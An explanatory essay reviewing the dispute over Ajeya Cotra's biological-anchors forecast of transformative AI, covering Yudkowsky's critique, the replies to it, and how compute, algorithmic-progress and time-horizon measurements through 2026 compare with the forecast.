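Cotra had allowed for growing knowledge by assuming that better algorithms would halve the required computing power every two to three years. When Yudkowsky applied this assumption to past systems, it seemed to him to imply that researchers could have matched GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with techniques from before 2017 and about twice the compute. They could also have built a professional-level Go program with 2006 techniques and 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's computing power. He found both implausible, because in 2006 nobody had a standard way to turn much more computation into better results. For example, the 2007 winner of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 separate models instead of training one large one.

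Cotra answered in the comments with her exact definition. A team about the size of AlphaGo's starts work in a given year, with two to five years to finish and as much computation as money can buy. The requirement for that year is the amount of compute the team's best plan would use. The team can invent new methods, so the definition does not imply that published 2006 techniques would have been enough. She thought such a team could have matched AlphaGo several years early with significantly more compute, but was not sure how much more. Her definition answers Yudkowsky's examples but makes the assumption very hard to check, since nobody ran such projects.

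Chess allows a rare direct measurement of how much hardware and software each contributed to progress. Paul Christiano compared Fritz, which won the 1995 world computer championship, with a much later program that could have won it with about one fiftieth of the computation. Modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by a factor of far more than 1,000, so hardware contributed more than software. But software contributed more to reaching the standard of 2015, because no amount of computation could have improved the old programs much.

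Mark Xu, another commenter, explained the reversal by suggesting that each algorithm has a range over which more compute helps, and that new algorithms mostly extend the range. Carl Shulman, who had criticised Legg's narrow forecast in 2009, added that compute had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. He also thought that many improvements in software followed from better hardware. If so, forecasters have good reason to watch compute even when they cannot foresee the next method, but they cannot infer from this how much compute general AI needs. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that Cotra's neural network anchors assume today's algorithms keep improving as they are scaled up to the size of a brain, and on Xu's account they might stop improving well before that.

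### The comparison with 20 watts

The brain runs on about 20 watts, but that figure doesn't help predict when general AI will arrive, because brains and chips use energy too differently for the totals to be comparable. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, so estimates of the brain's computing power don't help predict the date either. In his view, the comparison of computation looks better only because people know less about it.

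The blogger Scott Alexander reviewed the dispute in *Biological Anchors* (2022) and quoted Karnofsky's reply. Karnofsky said he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if AI performance improved systematically with power use, machines were just approaching the brain's power use, AI had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power, and there were no better measure. He thought computation was a better measure.

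The evidence supports Karnofsky on this point. A language model's loss falls predictably as its training compute grows, but drawing more power does not by itself lower the loss. If an old chip and a new one carry out the same training run, they produce the same model, although the old one uses far more electricity. So Yudkowsky's comparison does not prove that computation is as useless a guide as power.

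It exposes a gap in the forecast, though. The scaling laws describe one family of networks, which does not include the brain. To use the brain figure, a forecaster has to assume that brains and networks get roughly similar ability from similar amounts of computation, and measurements of the brain alone cannot justify that assumption.

Alexander found some indirect support in the report's comparisons of natural and human-made devices. The natural ones usually perform better by a few orders of magnitude, so a forecaster can allow for the difference. But the estimates span five orders of magnitude, and some of the ratios change quickly as technology improves. Solar panels were several orders of magnitude further behind nature a few decades ago.

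Alexander also described how a natural benchmark can go completely wrong. In his example, a Victorian scientist sees that the Moon travels through space and concludes that ships will do so once they are as big as the Moon. The largest ship in 1858 is about 200 metres long, and ships double in length every 18 years. The scientist takes the Moon to be 350,000 metres wide and so predicts that space travel will begin in 2052. Alexander chose the numbers to reach Cotra's median. The trend in ship length may be sound, but a ship's size doesn't determine whether it can reach space.

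### Birds and planes

Eleven months before Yudkowsky's dialogue, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described a case in which a natural benchmark had worked. In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021), he compared early engines with the muscles of birds and suspected that engines' power-to-weight ratio had determined when people would fly. He and an assistant plotted this ratio for engines up to the early twentieth century and found that it reached the level of bird muscle at about the time the Wright brothers flew. Someone in the 1890s who knew only the figure for birds and the trend in engines could have predicted the date fairly well.

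At that time, people understood little about how birds fly, including how a buzzard soars without flapping its wings and how birds stay stable in the air. The first aeroplanes lacked many of a bird's abilities and used energy much less efficiently. Kokotajlo argued that a better engine made up for this ignorance by making the design problem easier. With an engine 100 times as powerful for its weight, a crude frame with a rotor at each end could fly. He thought larger networks and longer training would likewise make it easier to find a working AI design. He did not claim that every design would work if enlarged, just as a huge engine would not have got Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine into the air.

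Kokotajlo used the same case to explain why the brain's complexity is poor evidence that AI is difficult. Even if a simple network ten times the size of a brain could match human abilities, evolution would have been unlikely to produce one. A brain that size would need ten times as much energy, and the longer childhood it required would give the animal more chances to die before reproducing. Evolution would probably have added instincts and specialized shortcuts to a smaller brain instead. The brain would therefore look intricate and efficient whether or not a simpler design was possible.

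Someone who points to an ability that brains have and machines lack must show that general AI needs the ability and that engineers will not reproduce it soon after their networks are large enough. Kokotajlo tried to make this case for learning from few examples. An AI that runs a company or leads an army might have to learn quickly, because the world would change before a slow learner gained enough experience. If networks learn faster only gradually as they grow, size alone would not solve the problem. He considered this a good argument but was not convinced, partly because a sceptic in 1895 could have argued just as plausibly that planes needed a bird's efficiency.

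The comparison with flight is a strong reply to the blueprint claim, since aeroplanes arrived without an explanation of bird flight. It gives much weaker support for using the brain as a benchmark. Kokotajlo called it weak evidence and wanted a study of other cases in which engineers had imitated nature. He lacked figures for many engines, and for many of the steam engines he used the weight of a whole locomotive. Engineers can also calculate the power needed to lift a given weight, but nobody has a comparable formula for the computation needed for intelligence. Kokotajlo's milestone for AI was a network as big as a human brain that trains for as long as a human lifetime. He deliberately left "size" and "training time" undefined, which makes the milestone harder to test than the one for flight.

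### The record of earlier forecasts

Yudkowsky also cited a rule from the writer Charles Platt that forecasts always put strong AI 30 years away. Cotra's median of about 2050, published in 2020, fit this rule almost exactly. He suspected that she could have adjusted uncertain inputs, such as the rate of algorithmic progress, until they gave an answer that sounded reasonable.

Matthew Barnett, a researcher who commented on the dispute, checked Platt's rule against a collection of past predictions from AI Impacts. When Karnofsky doubted the fit, Barnett calculated a trend line, which predicted that a forecast made in 2020 would put AI more than 30 years away. After he removed predictions for dates after 2100, the fit looked better and the typical forecast put AI 25 years away. Forecasters seem to favour dates a few decades ahead, but less consistently than Platt's rule implies.

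Alexander tested whether different inputs would change the answer. He gave more weight to the lifetime anchor and none to the long-horizon one, cut the maximum spending to 0.1% of GDP, and assumed a slower fall in computing prices and faster algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This suggests that Cotra did not need to choose her inputs carefully to get a date around the middle of the century. But some of Alexander's changes cancelled each other out, so this was not a demanding test.

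Yudkowsky also overstated the evidence that earlier forecasts failed, because Moravec's 1988 dates were for hardware. Christiano objected that saying a method "never works" makes sense only in comparison with a method that works better, and that Yudkowsky had not named one. Karnofsky thought that a 1988 forecast of AI in the 2010s would look impressive if AI arrived by the middle of the century, since most people in 1988 expected nothing like it. Yudkowsky declined to give a median year, though he admitted that his behaviour implied one well before 2050. Alexander found little other evidence of the date he expected beyond a not entirely serious even-odds bet on 2030 with the economist Bryan Caplan.

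Yudkowsky had a stronger argument against treating 2050 as the neutral answer for anyone who is unsure. Being unsure does not favour any particular year. A forecast with a median 50,000 years away spreads the probability much more widely and so appears even less confident, but it gives about a 99% chance that general AI will not arrive in the next 1,000 years, which is an extremely confident claim. Cotra's date therefore has to rest on evidence, and someone who rejects that evidence has no reason to move towards 2050 just to be modest.

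### A bound on the date

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended Cotra's report by narrowing its purpose, and he agreed with most of the criticisms he had heard. He doubted that anyone would build transformative AI by one enormous run of trial and error. He expected companies to earn money from narrow systems, attract investment and data, and gradually broaden what the systems could do. He also agreed that training data or suitable practice tasks might run short even if compute did not. Unlike climate models, which try to include every major influence on temperature, Cotra's model leaves out influences that will almost certainly matter.

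He still thought that, by a certain date, there would be so much compute that it would be surprising if nobody had succeeded. He gave his own probabilities for transformative AI and the range of other people's estimates that he could understand:

| Date | Karnofsky's estimate | Range he found reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| By 2036 | At least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| By 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| By 2100 | About 67% | 33% to 90% |

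These figures include a good deal of judgement. For most subjects, Karnofsky would take "mildly surprised if it didn't happen" to mean a probability of 60 to 65%. He lowered the probability of transformative AI by 2060 to 50% because he thought people who predict it bear some burden of proof.

Yudkowsky had anticipated this defence. In his dialogue, Open Philanthropy asks whether its calculation gives at least a soft upper bound on the compute required. He answers that the method it assumes would probably not work. He expected a GPT model, scaled up to the size of a brain and trained in the same way, to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, perhaps at the level of a future GPT-4. (Later models went well beyond GPT-4, though their developers had also changed the training.) The Open Philanthropy character then points out that this contradicts Yudkowsky's claim that the 2050 estimate is predictably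 too late, because if the method would fail at that scale, the requirement could be higher and the date later.

Yudkowsky conceded the point and separated his two claims. He held that the brain estimate is almost no evidence about dates, and also that AI would probably arrive sooner than Cotra expected. He expected an early date because better methods reduce the computation needed. Repeating evolution might take 10⁴³ operations, but he reckoned that gradient descent, the step-by-step reduction of error used in deep learning, had already cut about ten orders of magnitude from that figure. He expected later methods to bring the requirement closer to the computation used by a single brain.

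Karnofsky thought it was a mistake to be confident that a new method would take over by 2040, since neural networks had produced most of the breakthroughs for nearly a decade. Alexander added that the next method might need more compute, just as deep learning had needed more than Moravec imagined.

Cotra's figures give an upper limit on the date only under several assumptions:

- **The method works at the estimated scale.** A network of roughly brain size must be able to learn the necessary skills from the number of examples in the formula.
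- **The figure for the brain is not far too low.** If matching the brain took 10²¹ FLOP/s instead of 10¹⁵, the formula would raise the medium-horizon estimate from 3 × 10³⁴ to about 2 × 10⁴⁵ FLOP, more than the evolution anchor.
- **Other inputs keep up.** Developers must find enough data, tasks and researchers to use the compute.
- **The growth continues.** Computing must keep getting cheaper, and developers must keep raising their budgets without a ban or a long delay.

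Although the evolution anchor seems to avoid the first assumption, because evolution did produce intelligence, engineers would still need a simulated world that rewards intelligence and a set of possible designs that includes an intelligent one and is small enough to search. Critics of the report doubted that anyone knew how to specify such a set. The argument for an upper limit therefore supports taking AI seriously this century much more strongly than it supports a guarantee that AI will arrive by any particular year.

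### How much of the date comes from the brain

The pseudonymous blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the model mostly restates Moore's law, because its probabilities depend so heavily on how much cheaper computing becomes. Changing that one assumption gives these results:

| Improvement in computing per dollar | Chance of transformative AI by 2100 |
|---|---|
| None | 34% |
| About 860-fold | 52% |
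| About 86,000-fold | 66% |
| About 8.6 million-fold | 78% |

A later critic misread these figures as showing that an extra sixfold improvement raised the probability from 34% to 52%, and called the model nonsensical. Christiano, who disclosed that Cotra was his wife, pointed out that 34% was the result with no improvement, so the increase came from an 860-fold improvement. The critic corrected the error. Each tenfold improvement adds about six or seven percentage points throughout the table.

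The charge is partly right. The model does more than restate Moore's law, because even if computing stopped getting cheaper, it would still give a one in three chance of transformative AI by 2100 as budgets grow and algorithms improve. But its probability rises steadily from year to year, which shows how little the details of the anchors matter. Christiano explained that the model spreads its probability over about 20 orders of magnitude of compute, roughly 5% for each. Cotra's growth rates for the late 2020s together raise the effective compute of the largest training run about 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, which adds about two percentage points a year.

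Brain estimates set the range, from one lifetime of brain activity to all of evolution. Without them, a forecaster would have no particular reason to stop at 10⁴¹ FLOP instead of 10⁶⁰. Defenders of the evolution anchor argued on LessWrong that even a very high limit is informative for this reason. If probability is spread evenly over the orders of magnitude up to the limit, moving the limit from 20 orders of magnitude away to 40 halves the probability placed on the next tenfold increase. One critic replied that knowing how much computation a known slow method needs does little to predict when somebody will find a fast one. An even spread expresses ignorance, and the brain provides no evidence for it.

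Kokotajlo showed in the comments under Yudkowsky's dialogue that the two halves of Cotra's model can be used separately. He thought her framework was the best available, but when he used it he replaced the six anchors with his own probabilities for the compute required, though the anchors had influenced those probabilities. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026), which sides with Yudkowsky on the method, calls estimating that requirement the hard part of the problem. Yudkowsky's objections apply mainly to the half of the model that estimates it. The other half, which projects how much effective compute developers will have, does not depend on the brain.

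### A brain near its physical limits

Jacob Cannell, who writes on LessWrong, agreed with Yudkowsky that Cotra had spread her estimate over too many poorly grounded anchors, but he thought the brain was a much better guide than Yudkowsky allowed. Yudkowsky had written that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. Cannell answered that this limit, Landauer's minimum, is too low for any useful computer because it allows a calculation to be extremely slow or wrong half the time. He added that a synapse multiplies signals of varying strength, which is more than flipping a switch, and that moving signals around takes much of a brain's energy. As evidence that biology can be efficient, he noted that cells copy DNA for about one molecule of ATP, their energy carrier, per bit, which he put within a factor of ten of the minimum.

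*Brain Efficiency* (2022), an essay by Cannell, explains why this might matter for forecasts. If the brain were six orders of magnitude short of the practical limits, hardware could keep improving for perhaps two decades after it matched the brain. If the brain is already close to the limits, engineers will use up most of the possible improvement in matching it. General AI would then become feasible only near the end of Moore's law, and machines would take longer to pull far ahead of people.

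*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* directly disputes the physics. Before the dispute began, two physicists had told Carlsmith that they expected the brain to be far from Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel gave the example of a nerve signaling a leg to kick, which uses far more energy than the minimum needed to send so few bits. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert noted that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit.

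The physicists' remarks do not settle Cannell's claim, which was about the practical limits of conventional computers. The brain could be far from the theoretical minimum and still near what conventional hardware can achieve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* makes a similar distinction for chips, estimating that they could improve about 100-fold within the current approach, but a millionfold if they came close to Landauer's limit.

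Even if Cannell is right about energy, the consequences for dates are uncertain. One commenter, Adele Lopez, pointed out that a brain could use little energy for each operation and still use far more operations than a better algorithm would. Another commenter on *Brain Efficiency* noted that a design can be very efficient by one measure and inefficient by another, as with birds and planes. The brain evolved under a limit on how much food an animal could get, but a company can buy more electricity. Cannell accepted that energy is only a small part of the cost of computing.

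Cannell also believed that deep learning is partly a way of reverse engineering the brain. He argued that artificial networks and brains develop similar circuits when they learn from similar data. If so, the two use computation in related ways, which would weaken Yudkowsky's comparison with watts. Vision networks do resemble the visual cortex, which is some evidence for Cannell's view, although the resemblance levels off in larger networks.

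Cannell then compared the training compute of several AI systems with the lifetime computation of several animals. He claimed that Cotra's formula, applied to vision, would have predicted that machines were still far below the level of primates, which he thought they had already reached. Kokotajlo replied that this would be strong evidence for earlier dates if Cannell worked through the calculation.

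The comparison is hard because it requires deciding when a machine and an animal are equally capable. Cannell had matched a cat with an OpenAI program that plays the video game Minecraft, and at first wrote that the program played as well as expert humans. After an organiser of a Minecraft AI contest objected, Cannell narrowed the claim to the program's ability to craft diamond tools. The organiser still rated the program well below a cat.

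## 2022 to 2026: The compute forecasts set against what happened

Yudkowsky argued with Cotra's defenders mainly about method, because few of the predictions could be tested yet. By December 2026 forecasters could check most of the inputs to her forecast, but not its final result. AI has not raised economic growth to anything like the 30% a year that Cotra had in mind for transformative AI, so its arrival date is still unknown. Her median of 2052 looks late beside the dates forecasters now discuss, which are mostly between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

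### The hardware dates

Each forecaster compared a figure for the brain with a machine of some particular kind or price:

| Forecast | Brain figure | Compared with | Date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second | $10 million supercomputer | Before 2010 | Early, by 2004 |
| Moravec 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second | $1,000 computer | By 2030 | Early; graphics cards were close by 2009 |
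| Bostrom 1997 | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second | Fastest supercomputer | 2004–2008 to 2015–2024 | On time; lower figure by 2005, upper by 2022 |
| Moravec 1998 | 10¹⁴ operations per second | Home computer | Before 2030 | Roughly on course |
| Kurzweil 2005 | 10¹⁶ calculations per second | $1,000 computer | 2020 | Missed by a factor of 10 to 1,000 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom 2008 | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, for emulation | $1 million computer | 2019 at the earliest | Missed; a $600 million machine in 2022 |
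| Legg 2009 | None | Trend in supercomputers | Human-level AI, mean 2028 | Open |
| Cotra 2020 | 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, converted to 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP of training | Largest affordable training run | Transformative AI, median 2052 | Open; Cotra moved it to 2040 in 2022 |

Kurzweil's date was wrong because he expected computing power to double faster and faster. At the price of the chips Carlsmith described, $1,000 bought about 10¹³ FLOP/s in 2020, a thousandth of Kurzweil's figure. His figure counted only the simple calculations that neural networks need, which he took to be 100 times cheaper, but it was still ten times too high after allowing for that. Moravec's forecast for home computers is roughly on course at the same chip prices. If the price of computing power halves every 2.5 years, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁴ FLOP/s in about 2028.

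The forecast dates that proved accurate are evidence about the price of computing, and they would have been just as accurate if the figures had come from something other than a brain. General AI did not follow within a few years of supercomputers passing Moravec's first figure, or later Bostrom's highest one. Moravec had not expected it to, since he thought humanlike machines would come only with cheap computers.

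### Running compute in 2026

Carlsmith's figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is for running a finished program, and it can now be compared with programs that have a wide range of abilities. Developers of the strongest models do not publish their sizes, but Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, is known to have 405 billion parameters. Producing one token takes about two operations per parameter, or about 8 × 10¹¹ FLOP for this model. At 50 tokens a second, far faster than anyone talks, it needs about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, or 4% of Carlsmith's figure. A model would have to use ten trillion parameters for every token to need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at that speed.

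Today's best models may well be larger than Llama, but they probably still use less computing power than the estimate for the brain, even though they do a good deal of skilled work. Either that work needs less computation than the brain performs, as Carlsmith thought quite possible, or the abilities that models still lack would need the remaining computation.

Training on more data may explain part of the gap. A commenter on Cotra's 2022 revision pointed out that a person cannot take in more data without a longer childhood, so evolution may have made brains larger than they would need to be with more data. DeepMind had just shown with Chinchilla that a smaller network trained on more text could outperform a larger one.

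FLOP/s has also become a poorer guide to what a chip can run. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) gives the peak speed of Nvidia's Rubin chip as about 5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s in very coarse four-bit arithmetic, 50 times Carlsmith's figure for a whole brain. The chip reads about 22 terabytes a second from memory. To serve a single user, it must read all of a model's weights for each token. Llama's weights take up about 200 gigabytes at four bits each, so the chip could produce about 110 tokens a second, using less than 0.2% of its arithmetic speed. Serving many users at once uses more of that speed, but memory remains a constraint, which Carlsmith set aside by assuming a computer with enough of it. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 report by Jason Li that compares chips by memory and communication as well as FLOP/s.

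### Training runs against the anchors

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a plausible range of four to six. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020. The largest run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 1,700 times as much. Poleg charts Epoch AI's data to August 2026 in *Frontier training compute* and finds that growth is still exponential, but warns that estimates for recent models are uncertain.

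Cotra stated her anchors in terms of the algorithms of 2020, so comparing a later training run with them requires an adjustment for better algorithms. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI's figures suggest, one FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 240 in 2020. The training compute of Grok 4, released in July 2025, would then be equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

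| Anchor | Median (FLOP) | Grok 4's actual compute | Grok 4's effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime, before Cotra's adjustments | 10²⁴ | 500 times above | 120,000 times above |
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 20 times below | 12 times above |
| Short-horizon | 10³¹ | 20,000 times below | 80 times below |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 6 million times below | 25,000 times below |
| Medium-horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 60 million times below | 250,000 times below |
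| Long-horizon | 10³⁸ | 200 billion times below | 800 million times below |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 200 trillion times below | 800 billion times below |

Developers have far exceeded the compute of one human lifetime without producing transformative AI. This supports Cotra's decision to raise that anchor 10,000-fold, although she called the largest part of the increase somewhat arbitrary. A single data center could soon supply even the raised figure, about 10²⁸ FLOP, without counting algorithmic progress. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, expected a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be capable of more than 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. At 2 to 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP per run, the whole site could supply 10²⁸ FLOP in about two months.

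The last column depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. At Cotra's rate, five years of progress would have multiplied the value of a FLOP by about four instead of 240, and Grok 4 would still be below the adjusted lifetime anchor.

### Cotra's revision

Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, moved her median date for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040 and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. The most important reason was that she now thought automating most of the work of AI research would be enough for transformative AI, whereas in 2020 she had imagined a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, including scientific research in general. In her simplified example, if human researchers would need ten years to build an AI scientist and AI makes them ten times as fast, they need only one year.

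Because of the lower bar, she also expected a shorter effective horizon length. A model that mainly writes and tests code would not have to learn new skills as quickly as people do, so she gave more weight to short horizons, including the possibility that developers would simply scale up language models to about the size of a brain. She had seen little evidence that anyone could cheaply train machines to learn like people, but she had become less sure that this mattered.

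She also corrected an error in her starting point. A dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as much computation as she had assumed, a difference equal to about two and a half years of growth at the rate she assumed for the late 2020s.

The Chinchilla result pushed her the other way, toward later dates. Her formula took the size of the model from the brain and then calculated how much data a model of that size needs, and Chinchilla implied that it needs more. Several readers thought this was strange, because DeepMind had found a way to reach a given level of performance with less compute, which ought to bring AI closer. The result delays AI only in a forecast that requires a network as large as the brain figure implies, and developers have no reason to require that.

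Cotra described social pressures on her judgement in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier view look unreasonable, but most of her friends already expected AI soon. People later cited her list of changes in the dispute over whether she could have adjusted her inputs to get an acceptable date. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten pointed out that she had listed about five changes and that none was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Her date had moved by ten years, but she had left that rate, the input that later proved most mistaken, almost unchanged.

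### Davidson's model and Crox's check

Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, extended her framework in his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). In his model, AI that can do part of the work of research speeds up the research that improves AI, and investors spend more once they notice what AI can do. This feedback moved the median date from 2053 to 2043. His central estimate was that an AI able to do all of the economy's tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as one able to do a fifth of them, based partly on how animals' abilities change with brain size. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected the advance from a fifth of tasks to all of them to take about three years, with clearly superhuman AI within a year after that.

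In 2025, John Crox checked Davidson's assumptions against Epoch AI's measurements and found that effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's interactive model. Using the faster growth rate moved the model's forecast for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034.

Crox's second change was to lower the compute requirement. Davidson had started from 10³⁶ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, a figure based on Cotra's anchors. Crox instead estimated that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research and had used about 10²⁷ FLOP of effective compute. He then applied Davidson's estimate of the gap between partial and full automation and got a requirement of about 2 × 10³² FLOP, some 5,000 times lower than Davidson's. Together, the two changes moved the date to late 2028. After he allowed for slower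 growth in spending and for other scenarios, the average was about 2030.

Crox reached 2030 by making two changes. Assuming faster growth gave 2034, and replacing a requirement based on the brain with one based on what existing machines could do accounted for the rest of the shift. Scott Alexander's February 2026 review on Astral Codex Ten attributed the 2030 date only to Crox's use of Epoch AI's numbers, which left out the second change.

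### Why 2052 came out late

Alexander compared Cotra and Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's figures and found that effective compute had grown about 10.7-fold a year, not the 3.6-fold they had assumed. The 10.7 is the product of 3.6-fold growth in actual computation and a 3.0-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency. The two 3.6 figures match by coincidence.

The effect on the date is easy to work out. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Cotra's medium-horizon median is 3 × 10³⁴, so developers had 11 orders of magnitude to cross from 2020:

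| Yearly growth in effective compute | Where the rate comes from | Years needed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | Cotra's assumptions for the late 2020s | 28 | 2048 |
| 3.6-fold | Alexander's figure for Cotra and Davidson | 20 | 2040 |
| 8.3-fold | The same, with only algorithmic progress corrected | 12 | 2032 |
| 10.7-fold | Alexander's figure from Epoch AI's data | 11 | 2031 |
| 15-fold | Fivefold compute for language models, threefold algorithms | 9 | 2029 |

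Constant growth of 3.6-fold a year would give 2040. Cotra's model gives 2052 because its growth slows to about 2.5-fold a year after 2025 and to less than twofold once budgets reach 1% of GDP. Some of the gap comes from low growth in the 2020s and the rest from the slowdown she expected later.

About three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7 comes from algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year, but the measured rate was 200%. Her main source was a study of image recognition in which the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress because that study covered a narrow task with a clear score that many researchers could work on directly. If she had used the 16 months, the date in the table would have been about 2036. The larger mistake was relying on AlexNet at all. Later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold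 between tasks and is slowest on easy ones, where researchers have already found most of the improvements.

She was nearly right about how much companies would spend and how fast computation would get cheaper, but she left out the length of training runs. Epoch AI found that longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and warned that overall growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. The dates of about 2030 in the table therefore assume that developers find another way to keep up the pace.

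Alexander noted that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance of AI arriving as early as forecasters now typically expect. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had identified the reason earlier. Cotra gave the brain figures probability distributions but used single numbers for the growth rates, so her model left out uncertainty about the inputs that mattered most. Alexander found that keeping only the medium-horizon anchor hardly changes her median, because the highest and lowest anchors cancel out.

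### The argument over test-time compute

Alexander concluded that Cotra's method had mostly worked but that one bad input had made its forecast wrong. AI had improved in line with effective compute, as she expected, without the change of method that Yudkowsky had predicted. But Alexander gave Yudkowsky credit for arguing that if current methods needed until the 2050s, researchers would probably find better ones first, so AI would come before 2050 either way. Alexander thought this conclusion was sound, even though current methods had turned out to be the faster route.

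A rebuttal posted on LessWrong later in 2026 gave Yudkowsky much more credit. It argued that the change of method had already happened in 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. This reasoning uses test-time compute, which is computation spent while a model works on a problem instead of during its training. Earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times as much as GPT-4, yet progress sped up. On this view, Cotra's model left out a main cause of recent progress.

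The rebuttal also criticized the averaging of anchors. If a rough estimate multiplies five numbers and each is wrong by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the result is typically within a factor of five. The method fails if one of the numbers is unrelated to the quantity being estimated, and the rebuttal cited the count of nematodes as a sign that this had happened.

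Measurements support part of this. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI ability clearly accelerated at about the time the first reasoning models appeared, though mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers during training. A commenter replied that test-time compute cannot grow for long, because a model that uses enough of it soon costs more than a person. He estimated that it had given developers about two years of progress almost free without changing the longer trend.

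Correcting the growth rates for training is enough to move Cotra's date from 2052 to about 2031, so test-time compute does not explain why the forecast was too late. Yudkowsky was right that Cotra's date was too late, but he had expected language models to stall at about the level of GPT-4.

### Forecasts that measure the machines

In March 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, introduced a measure called the time horizon, which has largely replaced the brain in forecasts of this kind. Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it has a 50% chance of completing. The best model at the time had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest time horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since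 2019. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the AI research abilities of public models were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Cotra, whose 2020 report estimated what a mouse's or a person's brain would imply for a machine, now works at METR and forecasts this way herself, by extending a line through measured results. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she called the forecast much too conservative, because a new model had raised the longest horizon from about five hours to about 12. She warned against taking the 12 literally, since METR's tasks were nearly too easy to tell the best models apart and the plausible range ran from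 5 to 66 hours.

METR's time horizons measure how long a task a trained model can do, whereas the effective horizon length in Cotra's old formula is how long each training example must be. Alexander confused the two when he argued that METR's results rule out the short-horizon anchor because models can already do tasks lasting seconds and have not transformed the economy. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, which is about the shortest training example possible, and they now complete tasks that take people many hours. If anything, this counts in favour of short horizons in Cotra's sense. Grok 4's training compute was also about 80 times below the short-horizon anchor's median, so nobody has yet tested that anchor.

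The new measure has its own weaknesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the horizons with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI on their own work. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, estimates in METR's style were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than a test, and according to Naam, the gap is growing.

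Forecasting a date from time horizons also requires a threshold, as forecasting from estimates of the brain's computing power did. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, first used horizons to estimate the effective compute needed for an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using it. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledged that nobody knows what horizon such an AI would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They added two other ways to set the requirement, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue. They kept Cotra's idea of effective compute but replaced her biological anchors with measurements of AI.

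Their next forecast relied on the brain even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) led them to conclude that AI was already making progress at Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, had given this less than a 4% chance of happening so soon. They now expect an AI in 2027 that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They extrapolate trends in automation, in the speed-up researchers report, and in the quality of AI's research judgement compared with that of human researchers. The forecast still compares AI with people, but by their abilities instead of the FLOP/s of their brains.

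Anthropic blacked out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the basis of this forecast. METR thought much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also shortened his forecast in response, without returning to any estimate of the brain's computing power. He was less convinced than Lifland's group that progress would keep accelerating after AI takes over the research, because a shortage of compute for experiments might slow it.

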